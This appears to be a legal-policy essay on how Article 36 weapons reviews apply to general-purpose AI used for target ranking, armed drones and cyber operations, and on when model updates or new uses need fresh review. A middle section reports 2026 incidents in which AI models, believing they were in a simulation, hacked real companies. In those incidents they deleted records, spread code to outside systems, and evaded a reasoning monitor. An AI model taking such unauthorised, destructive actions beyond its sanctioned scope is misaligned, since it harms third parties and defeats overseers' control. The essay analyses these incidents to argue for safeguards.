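In the first version, the model decides only the order in which analysts work. They look at the original images and messages, and they can drop a target or add one that the model missed. A government that does not want to do a review has its strongest case here, because several human steps separate the list from any shell. But even a careful analyst may look at a building differently because it is at the top of the list. The better view is that the software is a means of warfare, because the force regularly uses it to direct attention to things the force may attack. Some governments will disagree, and the treaty's text does not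 rule out their view.

A review at this level could be fairly short. The reviewer would test how often the model puts civilian buildings near the top of the list, check that analysts can reach the original sources, and ensure the approval covers only this use of the list.

The second version is more dangerous, and the case for reviewing it is much stronger. The ministry may call the officer the decision-maker, but if the officer sees only the list and the model's reasons, the model has in effect chosen the targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as using a decision-support system as a de facto autonomous weapon. If it becomes the cell's normal practice, it also meets Buchan's test for a method, because it is a structural way of using artillery. A reviewer who learns that the ministry expects its officers to work like this should refuse to approve the procedure unless the officers can independently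 verify each target.

A limit on the number of targets would help prevent the first version from turning into the second. If tests show that an officer needs 15 minutes to check a target properly and eight officers are on duty, the cell can approve at most 32 targets an hour. The reviewer could make that figure a condition of approval and require the software to stop releasing new entries once the cell reaches it. An order to "exercise judgement" would be much easier to ignore when the enemy is advancing.

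In the third version, an officer watches the screen and can stop an attack but does not have to approve it, so the artillery fires if the officer is distracted. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target, and in automatic mode, the same equipment engages it by itself. Changing a setting could likewise turn the ministry's advisory tool into an autonomous weapon. The reviewer should then assess the model, the software that sends its output to the guns and the guns themselves as one weapon system, as Buchan does with Iron Dome. If the ministry wants to use the list only for advice, the reviewer should ask it to remove the connection to the guns, so that nobody can change the setting under pressure.

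## Models that act: armed systems and cyber operations

In the ministry's last two uses of its model, the output takes effect before any officer has looked at it. The output moves the drone in one case, and in the other, a cyber operation, it runs as commands on somebody else's computers. In both, no human decision comes between the software and the harm. Lawyers still disagree about how much of the equipment counts as the weapon, and about whether software that does no physical damage can be a weapon.

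### The armed drone

Suppose an operator picks a target on a screen and the model flies the drone there, even if the radio link fails on the way. The explosive charge is a weapon on every definition. Under the integral-element test, the reviewer also has to assess the airframe and the model, because the drone cannot attack without them. Buchan finds an unbroken chain in Iron Dome, and the drone has one too, since no human has to act between the operator's choice and the explosion. The weapon is therefore the whole drone, including the model.

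Only the copy of the model that flies the drone becomes part of the weapon, wherever it runs. If the model were too large to run on the drone, the ministry might run it on a server at the base and send flight commands by radio. The attack would then depend on the server as much as it would on an onboard computer, and the reviewer would have to test what the server does for the drone, even if clerks also used it to draft letters.

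The narrower American definition of a weapon system covers only components that do the damage themselves, so it would exclude the model. The reviewer would still have almost as much work, though, because they must determine whether a force can direct the drone at a specific military objective, which depends on the model.

A drone that only steers itself is not an autonomous weapon as the ICRC's position paper defines the term, but in practice steering can be hard to separate from choosing a target. An operator might mark a truck just before the link fails. The truck drives behind a warehouse, two similar trucks come out, and the model follows one of them. The model has then chosen which truck to destroy, although the ministry would describe this as navigation. A reviewer should therefore test what the drone does when it loses sight of its target.

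The ministry might also let the model choose targets from the start. In the ICRC's definition, a human activates an autonomous weapon, which then applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised *target profile*, such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. The technology can be crude; the ICRC's definition includes mines. With a general-purpose model, the operator might write the profile as a sentence, such as an order to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley. Nobody can list in advance everything the model will treat as an armoured vehicle, so the reviewer has to test it on farm tractors, ambulances, burnt-out tanks and vehicles whose crews are surrendering.

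Armed forces have so far kept autonomous weapons other than mines within fairly tight limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use these weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. A general-purpose model is attractive partly because it can handle scenes nobody prepared it for, so the ministry may be tempted to use the drone in a crowded town, where these limits would not hold. The ICRC also notes that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other systems make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

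According to Buchan, good test results may not show that a system based on neural networks can reliably tell fighters from civilians. Developers cannot always explain why such a system behaves as it does, so its past success may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also alter a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport. If technical experts cannot reassure the reviewer, Buchan suggests restricting the system to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to direct human control at all times.

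The ministry put the model on board so that the drone could cope with a lost link, so the reviewer cannot require constant human control. The reviewer could allow the drone to go on to a target that an operator has already approved, and require it to turn back if it can no longer identify that target. If the ministry wants the drone to look for new targets after losing contact, the reviewer should demand much stronger evidence, and without it should refuse approval for any area where civilians may be present. A plan to send out fifty drones together would need a further review, since Buchan treats swarming as a method of warfare. Because all fifty would run the same model, they could all mistake the same tractor for a tank.

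### When software is a weapon

Rule 103 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the ordinary categories of means and methods of warfare to software. Cyber weapons are cyber means of warfare used, designed or intended to be used to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Cyber means of warfare include both these weapons and their associated systems.

The first part of Rule 110 requires every state to ensure that the cyber means it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. Most of the Manual's experts thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. For parties to the Protocol, the fuller review duty in Article 36 also applies to cyber capabilities, according to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, an entry in the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE)'s online toolkit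 on cyber law.

Biller and Schmitt argue that code is never a means of warfare, because it is a message and the computer that receives it does the damage by acting on it. They compare a hacker with an intruder who walks into a factory and changes the cooling system's settings until the machinery overheats. The intruder has wrecked the plant without using a weapon, and a hacker who does the same from another country has only sent the instructions by a different route. They apply this reasoning both to Stuxnet, a program that made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site spin too fast, and to the 2015 operation against Ukraine's power grid, in which the attackers took control of the equipment in real time.

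The comparison with an intruder works less well for an AI agent. People are not equipment, so a human intruder is not a weapon, but the ministry acquires and installs an agent and can test it like other equipment. The claim that the receiving computer does the damage is also questionable. Biller and Schmitt accept that a biological agent directly inflicts harm by interfering with the natural functions of the victim's body. Stuxnet likewise made a machine malfunction, and it is hard to see why that effect is not also direct.

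Their view is still a useful warning about labels. US military doctrine uses "cyber attack" for many operations that are not attacks in law, and the US Air Force and the British defence ministry prefer the term cyber "capabilities" to "weapons". Neither has said publicly why. A ministry does not avoid a review by calling its software a "capability", because the software's effect matters more than its name.

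### Loss of function and loss of data

The Tallinn definition of a weapon depends on damage, but a program can make a computer useless without physically damaging it. It may leave a server unable to start, or erase its contents while the machine runs normally. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, and its drafters in the 1970s were not thinking about such cases. States disagree about how broadly to interpret this definition.

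The Tallinn experts accepted that losing functionality can count as damage, but they could not agree on how serious the loss has to be. On this view, an operation that disables equipment so badly that its owner must replace parts would be an attack, and the code would be a weapon. Some governments also count some purely virtual harm as an attack, such as interference with how a network works or the deletion or alteration of data. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand as examples.

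Whether data is an "object" is a separate dispute. If it is, the ban on attacking civilian objects protects civilian records, and an attacker must also weigh harm to them when striking a military computer. If it is not, a force could arguably erase a town's property records without breaking that ban. A state has reasons to resist a broad definition, because nearly every cyber operation changes some data, and treating each one as an attack would restrict even minor operations. But a narrow definition leaves out harm that people would feel much more than a broken window. A threshold based on how serious and lasting the consequences are would be better than one based on physical damage, although no treaty sets such a threshold.

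For a party to the Protocol, the dispute affects what the reviewer looks for more than whether a review is required. The CCDCOE toolkit's *Means and methods of cyber warfare* lists hacking and flooding a service with traffic as typical methods, and Biller and Schmitt accept that a cyber operation can be a method. A force that adopts such operations as a regular way of fighting must therefore review them, even if its software is not a weapon. The reviewer then needs to know whether the state regards disabling a network as an attack, since that determines whether the rules on distinction and proportionality apply in full.

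### Software that nobody made for war

Armed forces often use the same hacking tools as criminals and security testers, and many of these tools have no military origin. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue that states should legally review software not originally developed for military purposes when they acquire it for use in conflict. They draw on experience with cyber weapons to suggest how states should review AI, and their rule suits a licensed model well.

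Their wording needs limits. Armies also use payroll software in wartime, so "use in conflict" cannot be enough unless the software is used as a weapon, means or method of warfare. When the cyber branch starts using a model the ministry already has, nobody acquires anything, so the duty to review has to come from the word "adoption" in Article 36.

Vestner and Borgesano leave out cyber tools that a state intends to use only below the threshold of armed conflict. This makes sense, because an intelligence service that copies files from a foreign ministry in peacetime is not engaged in warfare. But the exclusion could become an easy excuse to avoid review, since a tool built for peacetime spying may be ready for war with hardly any changes. Costa Rica's stricter formula, quoted in the CCDCOE toolkit, would require review of ransomware and other malware that a state designs or *expects* to use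 in armed conflict. If a ministry's war plans assign a tool to the cyber branch, the ministry can hardly say that it expects only peacetime use.

### Models that entered real systems in 2026

General-purpose models pose a problem that older hacking tools did not, because a model that a company sells for writing letters, programming and research may also be able to break into computers. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into computers outside the systems they were supposed to be working on.

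In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents involving four versions of Claude. All occurred in security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models entered real organisations' systems. No human gave instructions during the runs, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its products.

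The models behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, and then entered a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were not.
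- An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model carried on in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, came to light later, and Anthropic has not studied it as closely.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the episodes as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September the company had changed its mind, finding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

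Other companies reported similar events. A Meta model hacked another company after the firm running the test mistakenly gave it internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* identifies that firm as Irregular, which also ran the test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

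None of these incidents was warfare. The companies had asked their models to break into something, but nobody intended them to attack these victims. The incidents are strong evidence that general-purpose models can break into real systems without step-by-step human direction, but weak evidence about what a model would do when asked to sort office files. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

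### Ability or intended use

A lawyer could classify such a model as a weapon based on its capabilities, or based only on its intended use. Existing definitions give some support to both positions.

The toolkit's entry on legal review treats at least any cyber tool *capable* of conducting an attack as a cyber weapon. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare also refers to what a weapon is capable of causing, and so do Vestner and Borgesano. A capability test is useful in practice because a state cannot avoid it by describing the purchase as office software, and because the reviewer sees the model before a unit under pressure puts it to another use. The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for this test because the harm to outside companies came from capabilities that the developers believed they had contained.

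The best objection to an ability test is that it would make almost everything a weapon. More than a billion people use AI, and a ministry could hardly buy a good programming assistant that couldn't help someone break into a computer system. Some of the Tallinn experts also apply the old ban on moving munitions across a neutral country to cyber weapons. If ability were enough, a state at war might violate neutrality by updating its word-processing assistant through a data centre in a neutral country. An ability test would also have to specify whether it covers the model alone or the product with its safeguards. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, so the same model may be dangerous in a test laboratory and much less so as a product.

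The definitions that mention capability do not rely on it alone either. The Harvard manual requires a thing to be both capable of causing harm and "used in combat operations".

Other definitions depend on purpose. Australia, a party to the Protocol, uses one of these, and its guide expressly covers intangible devices. The US Air Force describes a cyber capability by its intended effect on an adversary's information or networks. The toolkit quotes Gary Brown and Andrew Metcalf's definition, which requires that an object be designed for the *primary purpose* of killing, injuring, damaging or destroying, and that it be developed or obtained for that purpose.

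Brown and Metcalf's version would exclude a general-purpose model even if a cyber unit repeatedly used it to wreck power stations, because its maker designed it for other things. This is a serious weakness in any test that depends on the maker's purpose. The Tallinn Manual avoids it by treating use, design and intention as alternatives, so the ministry's own use is enough to include the model.

The 2026 incidents raise the harder objection to an intended-use test. Nobody at Anthropic, Meta or Google intended to break into those organisations. Likewise, an agent that a ministry told to restore a lost connection might enter a hospital's network in enemy territory, and a lawyer who asked only about intentions would have approved it as a maintenance tool. But an accident does not make a thing a weapon. If an army truck's brakes fail and it hits a crowd, the army should have tested the brakes,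 which does not mean it should have reviewed the truck under Article 36. Ordinary security testing and the ministry's duty of constant care for civilians would address this danger better than a wider definition of weapons.

Intended use is therefore the better test, provided that it includes the use a well-informed official would expect as well as the use written in the contract. A model's abilities are evidence of its intended use. If tests show that a model can break into well-defended systems and the licence goes to a cyber unit with permission to act on outside networks, its likely use is fairly obvious. If the licence goes to the personnel office, the ability is a reason to restrict the model's permissions but not to call it a weapon. A ministry could require its technical staff to tell the weapons reviewers whenever a licensed model shows this ability, so that someone checks who will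 have access to it.

### The ministry's cyber agent

The ministry's fifth use meets the intended-use test, because the cyber branch has given the model a goal, hacking tools and permission to act on the adversary's network. How the model is classified still depends on the task and on what the state considers an attack.

| What the agent does | Tallinn Manual | States that count loss of function or data | Biller and Schmitt |
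| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks for weaknesses in the ministry's own network | Neither weapon nor method | Neither | Neither |
| Copies files from the adversary's network | Possibly a method | Possibly a method | Possibly a method |
| Erases records but leaves the computers working | Disputed | Weapon | At most a method |
| Disables servers until the owner replaces parts | Weapon | Weapon | At most a method |
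| Makes machinery destroy itself | Weapon | Weapon | At most a method |

If the ministry expects an agent to carry out several of these tasks, the review should cover the most harmful of them. As with the drone, the weapon is the model together with its tools and permissions. Changing the permissions may turn an agent that only copies files into one that can also destroy them. Germany reviews tailor-made tools while planning each operation, but the ministry can test much of a general agent's behaviour before there is a target.

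The reviewer can use these incidents to decide what to test. Opus 4.7 targeted the wrong company because of a shared name, which in wartime would be a failure of distinction. Mythos 5's code ran on systems unrelated to its task. The Protocol prohibits weapons whose effects a force cannot limit to a military objective. A cyber weapon that spreads this way may be one of them, so the reviewer should refuse approval unless the ministry can contain its effects.

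Clear instructions would help. Anthropic's prompts did not list which systems were off limits, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the company added clues that it was unauthorised. But instructions are not enough on their own. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30 percent of the time. A reviewer should therefore require a technical barrier that blocks connections to any system outside an approved list, and have someone other than the supplier check that it works.

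The agent's own account of what it is doing is not a reliable safeguard. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The cyber branch should monitor what the agent does to other computers, and an officer should be able to cut its connection at any point in an operation, which may last more than a day.

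## When a changed model or a changed use counts as new

Suppose the ministry's reviewers approve the target-ranking tool in March, and in June the supplier replaces the model behind it. The tool has the same name, screen and users, but it may now produce a different list. Article 36 covers only a *new* weapon, means or method of warfare, and the treaty does not say when something a state already has becomes new again.

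### New to the state

The ICRC's list includes first acquisitions, so "new" means new to the state rather than new to the world. Britain applies the rule this way. Buchan quotes a British statement that the government reviews equipment even when another state's forces already use it and have reviewed it.

Novelty affects only whether a review is due. Vestner and Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, point out that whether a weapon is lawful does not depend on how new it is. Poison is one of the oldest weapons and is still unlawful.

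The word "new" excludes whatever a state already has in its stores. In 1999 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent encouraged governments to set up procedures that also covered weapons "held in their inventories". Such procedures would have closed much of the gap, but governments were not obliged to adopt them.

With software, a state can acquire something new without noticing. For example, a supplier might use a routine update to add a general-purpose model to a mapping program that the ministry has licensed for years. The contract and the program's name would stay the same, but artillery planners would now have an assistant that suggests targets.

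### Significant, minor and material changes

The Tallinn Manual distinguishes between "significant changes" to a cyber tool, which require a new legal review, and "minor changes", which do not because they leave the tool's operational effects unchanged. The distinction suits cyber tools because their makers often alter them for each operation. Vestner and Borgesano propose using the same standard for AI systems but admit that the boundary is hard to draw.

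Buchan's version is that an existing weapon, means or method becomes new when it undergoes a *material change*, which reviewers have to judge case by case. He gives an example on each side of the line:

- A state runs software that defends its own networks. Somebody then alters it to strike back at the enemy on the enemy's networks. This needs a review.
- A state makes an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter so that it uses less fuel. This does not need a review, because the drone's functionality is materially the same.

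The examples are clear because one changes what the software is for and the other changes only what the drone costs to run. But a lighter drone may also drift more in the wind, and if it misses more often as a result, the change is material. Reviewers should therefore judge a change by its effects, not by how much engineering went into it. This is especially true of models, since adding one sentence to the instructions can reorder a target list, while months of retraining may barely change it.

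Governments set the threshold in different places. In its statement, Britain promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The Australian Department of Defence's internal rules require review of new or "materially modified" weapons, means and methods before they enter service. In the United States, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons provides for legal review when officials intend to acquire or modify one, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The British wording is the most useful for a licensed model because it explicitly covers changes in use, and a ministry can put a model to a new use without modifying it.

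### Review throughout a system's life

Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and into service. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders support reviews of this kind in their 2023 article.

*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a piece by Sanders and Copeland for the International Law Association's Australian branch, compares two uses of a heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires it, the reviewer presumes that the soldier will obey the law and looks only at the gun. If the same gun defends a position by itself, it has to tell civilians from fighters, so the reviewer has to assess whether it can.

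They think one review before service cannot settle this, because the weapon will be used in surroundings that differ from those in its tests. They imagine a drone that can identify a military target from 300 metres in clear conditions but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. A weapon that learns in service may also change how it operates, and engineers will keep improving the technology.

Sanders and Copeland do not want a full review of every adjustment. A lawyer in the field could assess small operational changes, building on the reviews done before the weapon entered service. Larger changes, such as adding machine learning or improving the system's reasoning about context, would go to the strategic level of government.

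Buchan rejects continuous review. He argues that if an existing weapon becomes new only through a material change, Article 36 does not require a state to keep reviewing it between such changes. This is a persuasive reading of the treaty. Drafters who wanted permanent supervision would be unlikely to have limited the duty to what is new, and Sanders and Copeland argue mainly from the technology, not from the word "new".

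Buchan's account of AI makes his test harder to apply, though. He warns that a system that learns in service may develop "emergent behaviour" that breaks the law. Such a system could change materially without anybody deciding to change it, and the state would find out only by checking. His test therefore depends on continuous technical monitoring, even if lawyers become involved only when the monitoring detects a change. The two positions are closer than they first appear, but they still differ over small changes, which a field lawyer would look at under one position but nobody would have to look at under the other.

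Continuous learning is also less of a problem with most licensed models than with the weapons Sanders and Copeland had in mind. A language model's weights normally stay fixed until somebody retrains or replaces the model. The ministry's system will change mostly when people install a new version, connect a database or rewrite the instructions. A system that stores notes from earlier sessions and reads them back is an exception, because its output can change from week to week without anyone deciding to change it.

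Even Australia does not clearly promise to review all military AI in service. *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) mostly concerns AI other than autonomous weapons. It accepts that military capabilities must comply with the law throughout their life cycle, but it places legal reviews at the treaty's four stages of study, development, acquisition and adoption. An Australian ministry that read the two documents together could review an autonomous drone again in service, but a target-ranking tool only once.

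### Six changes to a licensed model

A change to a model or its use may mean that the approval reviewers gave the ranking tool no longer covers it. A change may also turn the office assistant, which nobody has reviewed because it only drafts letters, into a means or method of warfare for the first time. Nobody wrote the tests with licensed general-purpose models in mind, so the answers below are based on the tests' wording. The answers also assume that the ranking tool needed a review to begin with, as it does on Buchan's reading.

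| Change | Office assistant | Ranking tool, on the Tallinn Manual's and Buchan's tests | Ranking tool, on the life-cycle view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's new version | No review | Review if the list changes in ways that matter | At least a field review |
| Fine-tuning on military data | First review if the ministry is training it to find or rank targets | Review in most cases | Review |
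| New tool or data feed | First review if it now regularly supplies targeting information | Review if it affects which targets rank high | Field review, or a full one for a major new source |
| Wider permissions | First review if it can now direct weapons or attack a network | Review if it can now act on the list itself | Full review if it can now act on the list itself |
| New group of users | First review if they regularly choose targets with it | Review if the way of using the list changes | At least a field review |
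| Ability discovered in an unchanged model | No review, but limit its permissions | No review until somebody plans to use the ability | Review if the ability could affect targeting |

A new version from the supplier is the most frequent change and the hardest to judge in advance. It has the same function, but every weight may be different. It may be better on average but worse in an important respect, such as recognising more tanks but also mistaking more ambulances for trucks. The ministry can't tell whether the change is minor until it has rerun the tests from the original review and compared the results for each category.

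Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* advises defence companies to keep logs that show a state exactly what changed between releases. The author is a barrister seeking such companies as clients, but the advice is sound. It works less well for a general-purpose model than for ordinary software, because the supplier can list the model's new features but not every question it will now answer differently.

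Small changes can also add up. If each update alters two entries in a list of 100, no single update looks significant, but after twenty updates as many as 40 entries could be different. The ministry should therefore compare each version with the one the reviewers approved, not with the previous one.

Fine-tuning is easier to classify, because its purpose is to change how the model behaves. If the ministry trains the ranking tool to recognise a type of vehicle it could not recognise before, the tool will put different things on the list. Training it to use the army's report format is usually a minor change, but the technical staff should still rerun the tests, because training on one kind of example can affect a model's answers on others.

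A new data feed doesn't change a model's weights, but it may matter more than a change that does. Suppose a ministry has a ranking tool that uses satellite images and patrol reports, and then adds mobile phone locations. The tool may start to rank houses highly because of who has visited them. By contrast, adding a function that only exports the finished list to a spreadsheet would be a minor change under any test.

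Buchan's example of defensive software modified to strike back is a good guide to cases where an agent is given wider permissions. The software in his example needs a review because its function has changed from defence to attack. Adding a few addresses to an agent's settings file may produce the same change. A lawyer could object that Buchan writes about modified software and nobody has modified the agent's software, but the reason for the review applies to both.

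Giving the ranking tool to a second artillery headquarters with the same training and procedures is not a substantive change. Giving it to patrol commanders who have no analysts is one, because the reviewers approved a tool whose output analysts would check. The artillery would then choose targets differently, even though the tool was the same.

In the last case, only the ministry's knowledge changes. A tester might find that the model behind the ranking tool can work out from scattered reports who lives in a particular building. Under the Tallinn Manual's test and Buchan's, there is no change to assess until somebody plans to use that ability. But the campaign group Article 36 (2016) suggested procedures that trigger a further review whenever new evidence of harm emerges. The group based this on research into how other fields are regulated, so it is a proposal for good practice, not a reading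 of the treaty. The proposal also fits an ability that has already hurt somebody better than one a tester has just found.

However, the rule on expected use provides a legal basis for the same result. If analysts learn that the model can identify residents, a well-informed official would soon expect some of them to use it that way, and the approval would no longer cover all the expected uses.

### Project Maven

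The best-known example of a changed use is Project Maven, which began by sorting video footage. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that operators experimented with the tool and that it later took on targeting functions. They call this "intention creep". They argue that a system approved for one use may fall outside that approval once its function changes, and that it then needs a fresh review. This is one reason they think a single review before deployment may no longer be enough.

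The term describes well how a use can change without one clear decision. Maven doesn't fit it perfectly, because the software changed too. The Maven Smart System that US forces used against Iran is a very different product from the original video sorter. Maven is also not evidence that a review failed. Assaad and Dorsey do not describe a review, and the Pentagon may not have considered one necessary at any stage, since US review policy covers only weapons and weapon systems.

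A state bound by Article 36 that took the same path would have to decide when the review was due. Waiting for the next software release would be too late, because the operators' experiments come before it. The treaty's word "study" may already cover those experiments. Buchan holds that a state developing surveillance software for its police must review it as soon as the state decides that the software has a military application. The same reasoning applies to a video tool that a headquarters is testing for targeting. Buchan adds that a review at such an early stage can be light, which answers the worry that lawyers would stifle experiments.

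It is hard to say that the state is studying the tool if a single analyst tries it on their own initiative, but it is if headquarters organises a trial. By the time the unit relies on the tool for real targets, the state has adopted it, and the review should be complete.

### A new use of unchanged software

At least on McClelland's wide definition, an office assistant becomes a means of warfare when a targeting cell adopts it. That means of warfare is new to the state even if the software has not changed. An official would therefore be wrong to argue that nothing is new because the ministry bought the software two years ago.

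Under a narrower definition of "means", the assistant still isn't one. But the cell's procedure for choosing targets with it can be a new method if it is a settled practice and not one soldier's improvisation. The ICRC's factsheet refers to modified methods as well as modified weapons and means, so a review may be needed even when the equipment hasn't changed.

The answer is different when the software was a means of warfare all along. Suppose the reviewers approved the ranking tool for vehicles in open country, and the army then uses it for buildings in a city. The means is the same, but the method is new, and the tests on vehicles provide almost no evidence of how well the tool ranks buildings.

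Some new uses are neither a new means nor a new method of warfare. For example, the personnel office may start using the assistant to plan training courses, or a commander may break a condition of the approval. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that tells fighters from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed in bad weather. He would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist for such a vehicle. A commander who sends it out at high speed in a storm has ignored the existing review rather than created a new weapon, so a second review would not help.

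### Who would notice

Procurement staff see contracts, so they will probably notice a new product but not a new use of an old one. Technical staff see new versions, fine-tuning and permissions, but may not know how a targeting cell uses the output. Weapons reviewers learn of a change only if someone else tells them about it.

Australia's internal rules require staff, and contractors whose contracts say so, to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in a planned acquisition or modification. The rules should cover the supplier's new version if somebody treats it as a modification. They probably wouldn't cover an officer typing a new instruction into the office assistant, because that involves no formal decision.

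The people most likely to notice a new use are the users and the lawyer who advises their commander. The ICRC's Guide notes that Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. Vestner and Borgesano think that Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning could be a template for AI. An advantage of this practice is that a lawyer is present when the use changes. A field lawyer may not be able to judge a model's test results, but only has to recognise that the unit is using the model in a way the approval does not cover and pass the question on.

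To do that, the lawyer needs to know what the approval covers. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting on autonomous weapons, where participants said that users and their legal advisers should understand the conditions for which a weapon had been reviewed. They could then tell whether a new situation needed another review or only ordinary legal advice on the operation. Since reviews are often classified, a ministry may have to write a short summary that the unit's lawyer can read. The office assistant has no approval, so its licence should include a plain statement that nobody has reviewed it for choosing targets.

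### When the law changes

A review can also go out of date when the law changes, even if the model, its users and its tasks stay the same. Buchan holds that a state must carry out a new review when its obligations under international law change, and the Guide advises one when a state joins a relevant treaty. Even on a strict reading, under which the weapon is not new and the state only has to obey the new rule, the state can hardly obey a new general rule, such as a limit on autonomous targeting, without finding out which of its weapons can meet it.

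This part of Buchan's view seems hard to reconcile with his rejection of reviews of weapons already in service. If a change in the law can make an unchanged weapon reviewable, it is not obvious why a discovery about the weapon should not do the same, since either can mean that the earlier approval no longer holds.

The most obvious candidate for such a change is a treaty on autonomous weapons, but parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to launch treaty negotiations when they met in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"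 whose legal status they left open. The ministry therefore has no new treaty text to review its drone against.

Some states consider rules that do not yet bind them. In its directive, Norway tells reviewers to consider rules that are likely to apply to the country in the near future. Buchan regards this as policy rather than an Article 36 requirement, and he thinks the motive is almost certainly to save money, since few governments want to develop a weapon that a treaty may soon ban.

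A treaty enters into force on a set date, but customary law and the interpretation of existing treaties change gradually, and Buchan expects AI itself to influence both. Sometimes a government's own statement sets the date of a change. If the ministry's government announced that it now regards deleting an enemy's data as an attack, it would also regard the cyber agent that erases records as a weapon, even though the agent's code had not changed. The reviewers would then have to review the agent again and test whether it can tell a military database from a hospital's.

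## What states review in practice

Most states bound by Article 36 seem to have no procedure for reviewing weapons, so nobody in those states is responsible for noticing when a model acquires a new use. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty countries, which comes from an article on the blog of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Nobody seems to have published a newer count. The United States and Israel review weapons but are not parties to the Protocol, so if the count includes them, at most 17 of the 175 parties have shown that they review weapons as the treaty requires.

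The true number may be higher, since a government can review every weapon it buys without telling anyone, but other evidence also suggests that it is low. Buchan quotes Boulanin, who wrote in 2015 that the "vast majority" of states had no review procedure. That autumn, Britain held the first international forum on weapons reviews, and fourteen states were its main participants. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate told this expert group on autonomous weapons in September that some parties to the Protocol still lacked procedures, while some states outside it had effective ones.

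### Secret results

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2016 paper *UK Weapon Reviews* gives the usual reason for keeping reviews secret, which is that they deal with classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them. This is a real concern with AI, because an enemy who read that a target-ranking model often overlooks vehicles under netting would hide more vehicles that way.

Keeping a review's results secret is easier to justify than keeping the review itself secret. A government could announce that it had reviewed a type of software, and which uses it had approved, without publishing error rates. No government appears to have made such an announcement about a general-purpose or language model, or to have said that it considered one and decided no review was required, though reviews may have happened in secret. The closest public example is American testing of new versions of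 Claude before operational use, but that testing is technical rather than legal.

### States outside the Protocol

Secrecy also makes it harder to show that customary law requires reviews. A practice becomes customary law when states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it, and reviews that other states never hear about are poor evidence of either.

Buchan describes a further difficulty, the "Baxter paradox". When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose conduct could show that the same rule exists independently of the treaty. If Norway reviews a missile, for example, it may just be obeying the Protocol. International courts have sometimes treated very wide and representative participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. That evidence is stronger if successive treaties contain the same rule, and Buchan mentions the St Petersburg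 Declaration of 1868 as an earlier source of the duty to review. That seems a generous reading, because a right to reach an understanding about future weapons is quite different from a duty on each state to review its own.

Buchan sees two problems with finding a customary rule in this way. Many of the parties apparently do not comply, and the states outside the treaty that do review weapons either deny that the law requires it or avoid saying so. The United States has rejected the view that Article 36 is customary law. At a UN meeting in April 2016, Israel called reviews the "best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but said that Article 36 did not bind it. Israel spoke of reviewing new weapons but not new methods.

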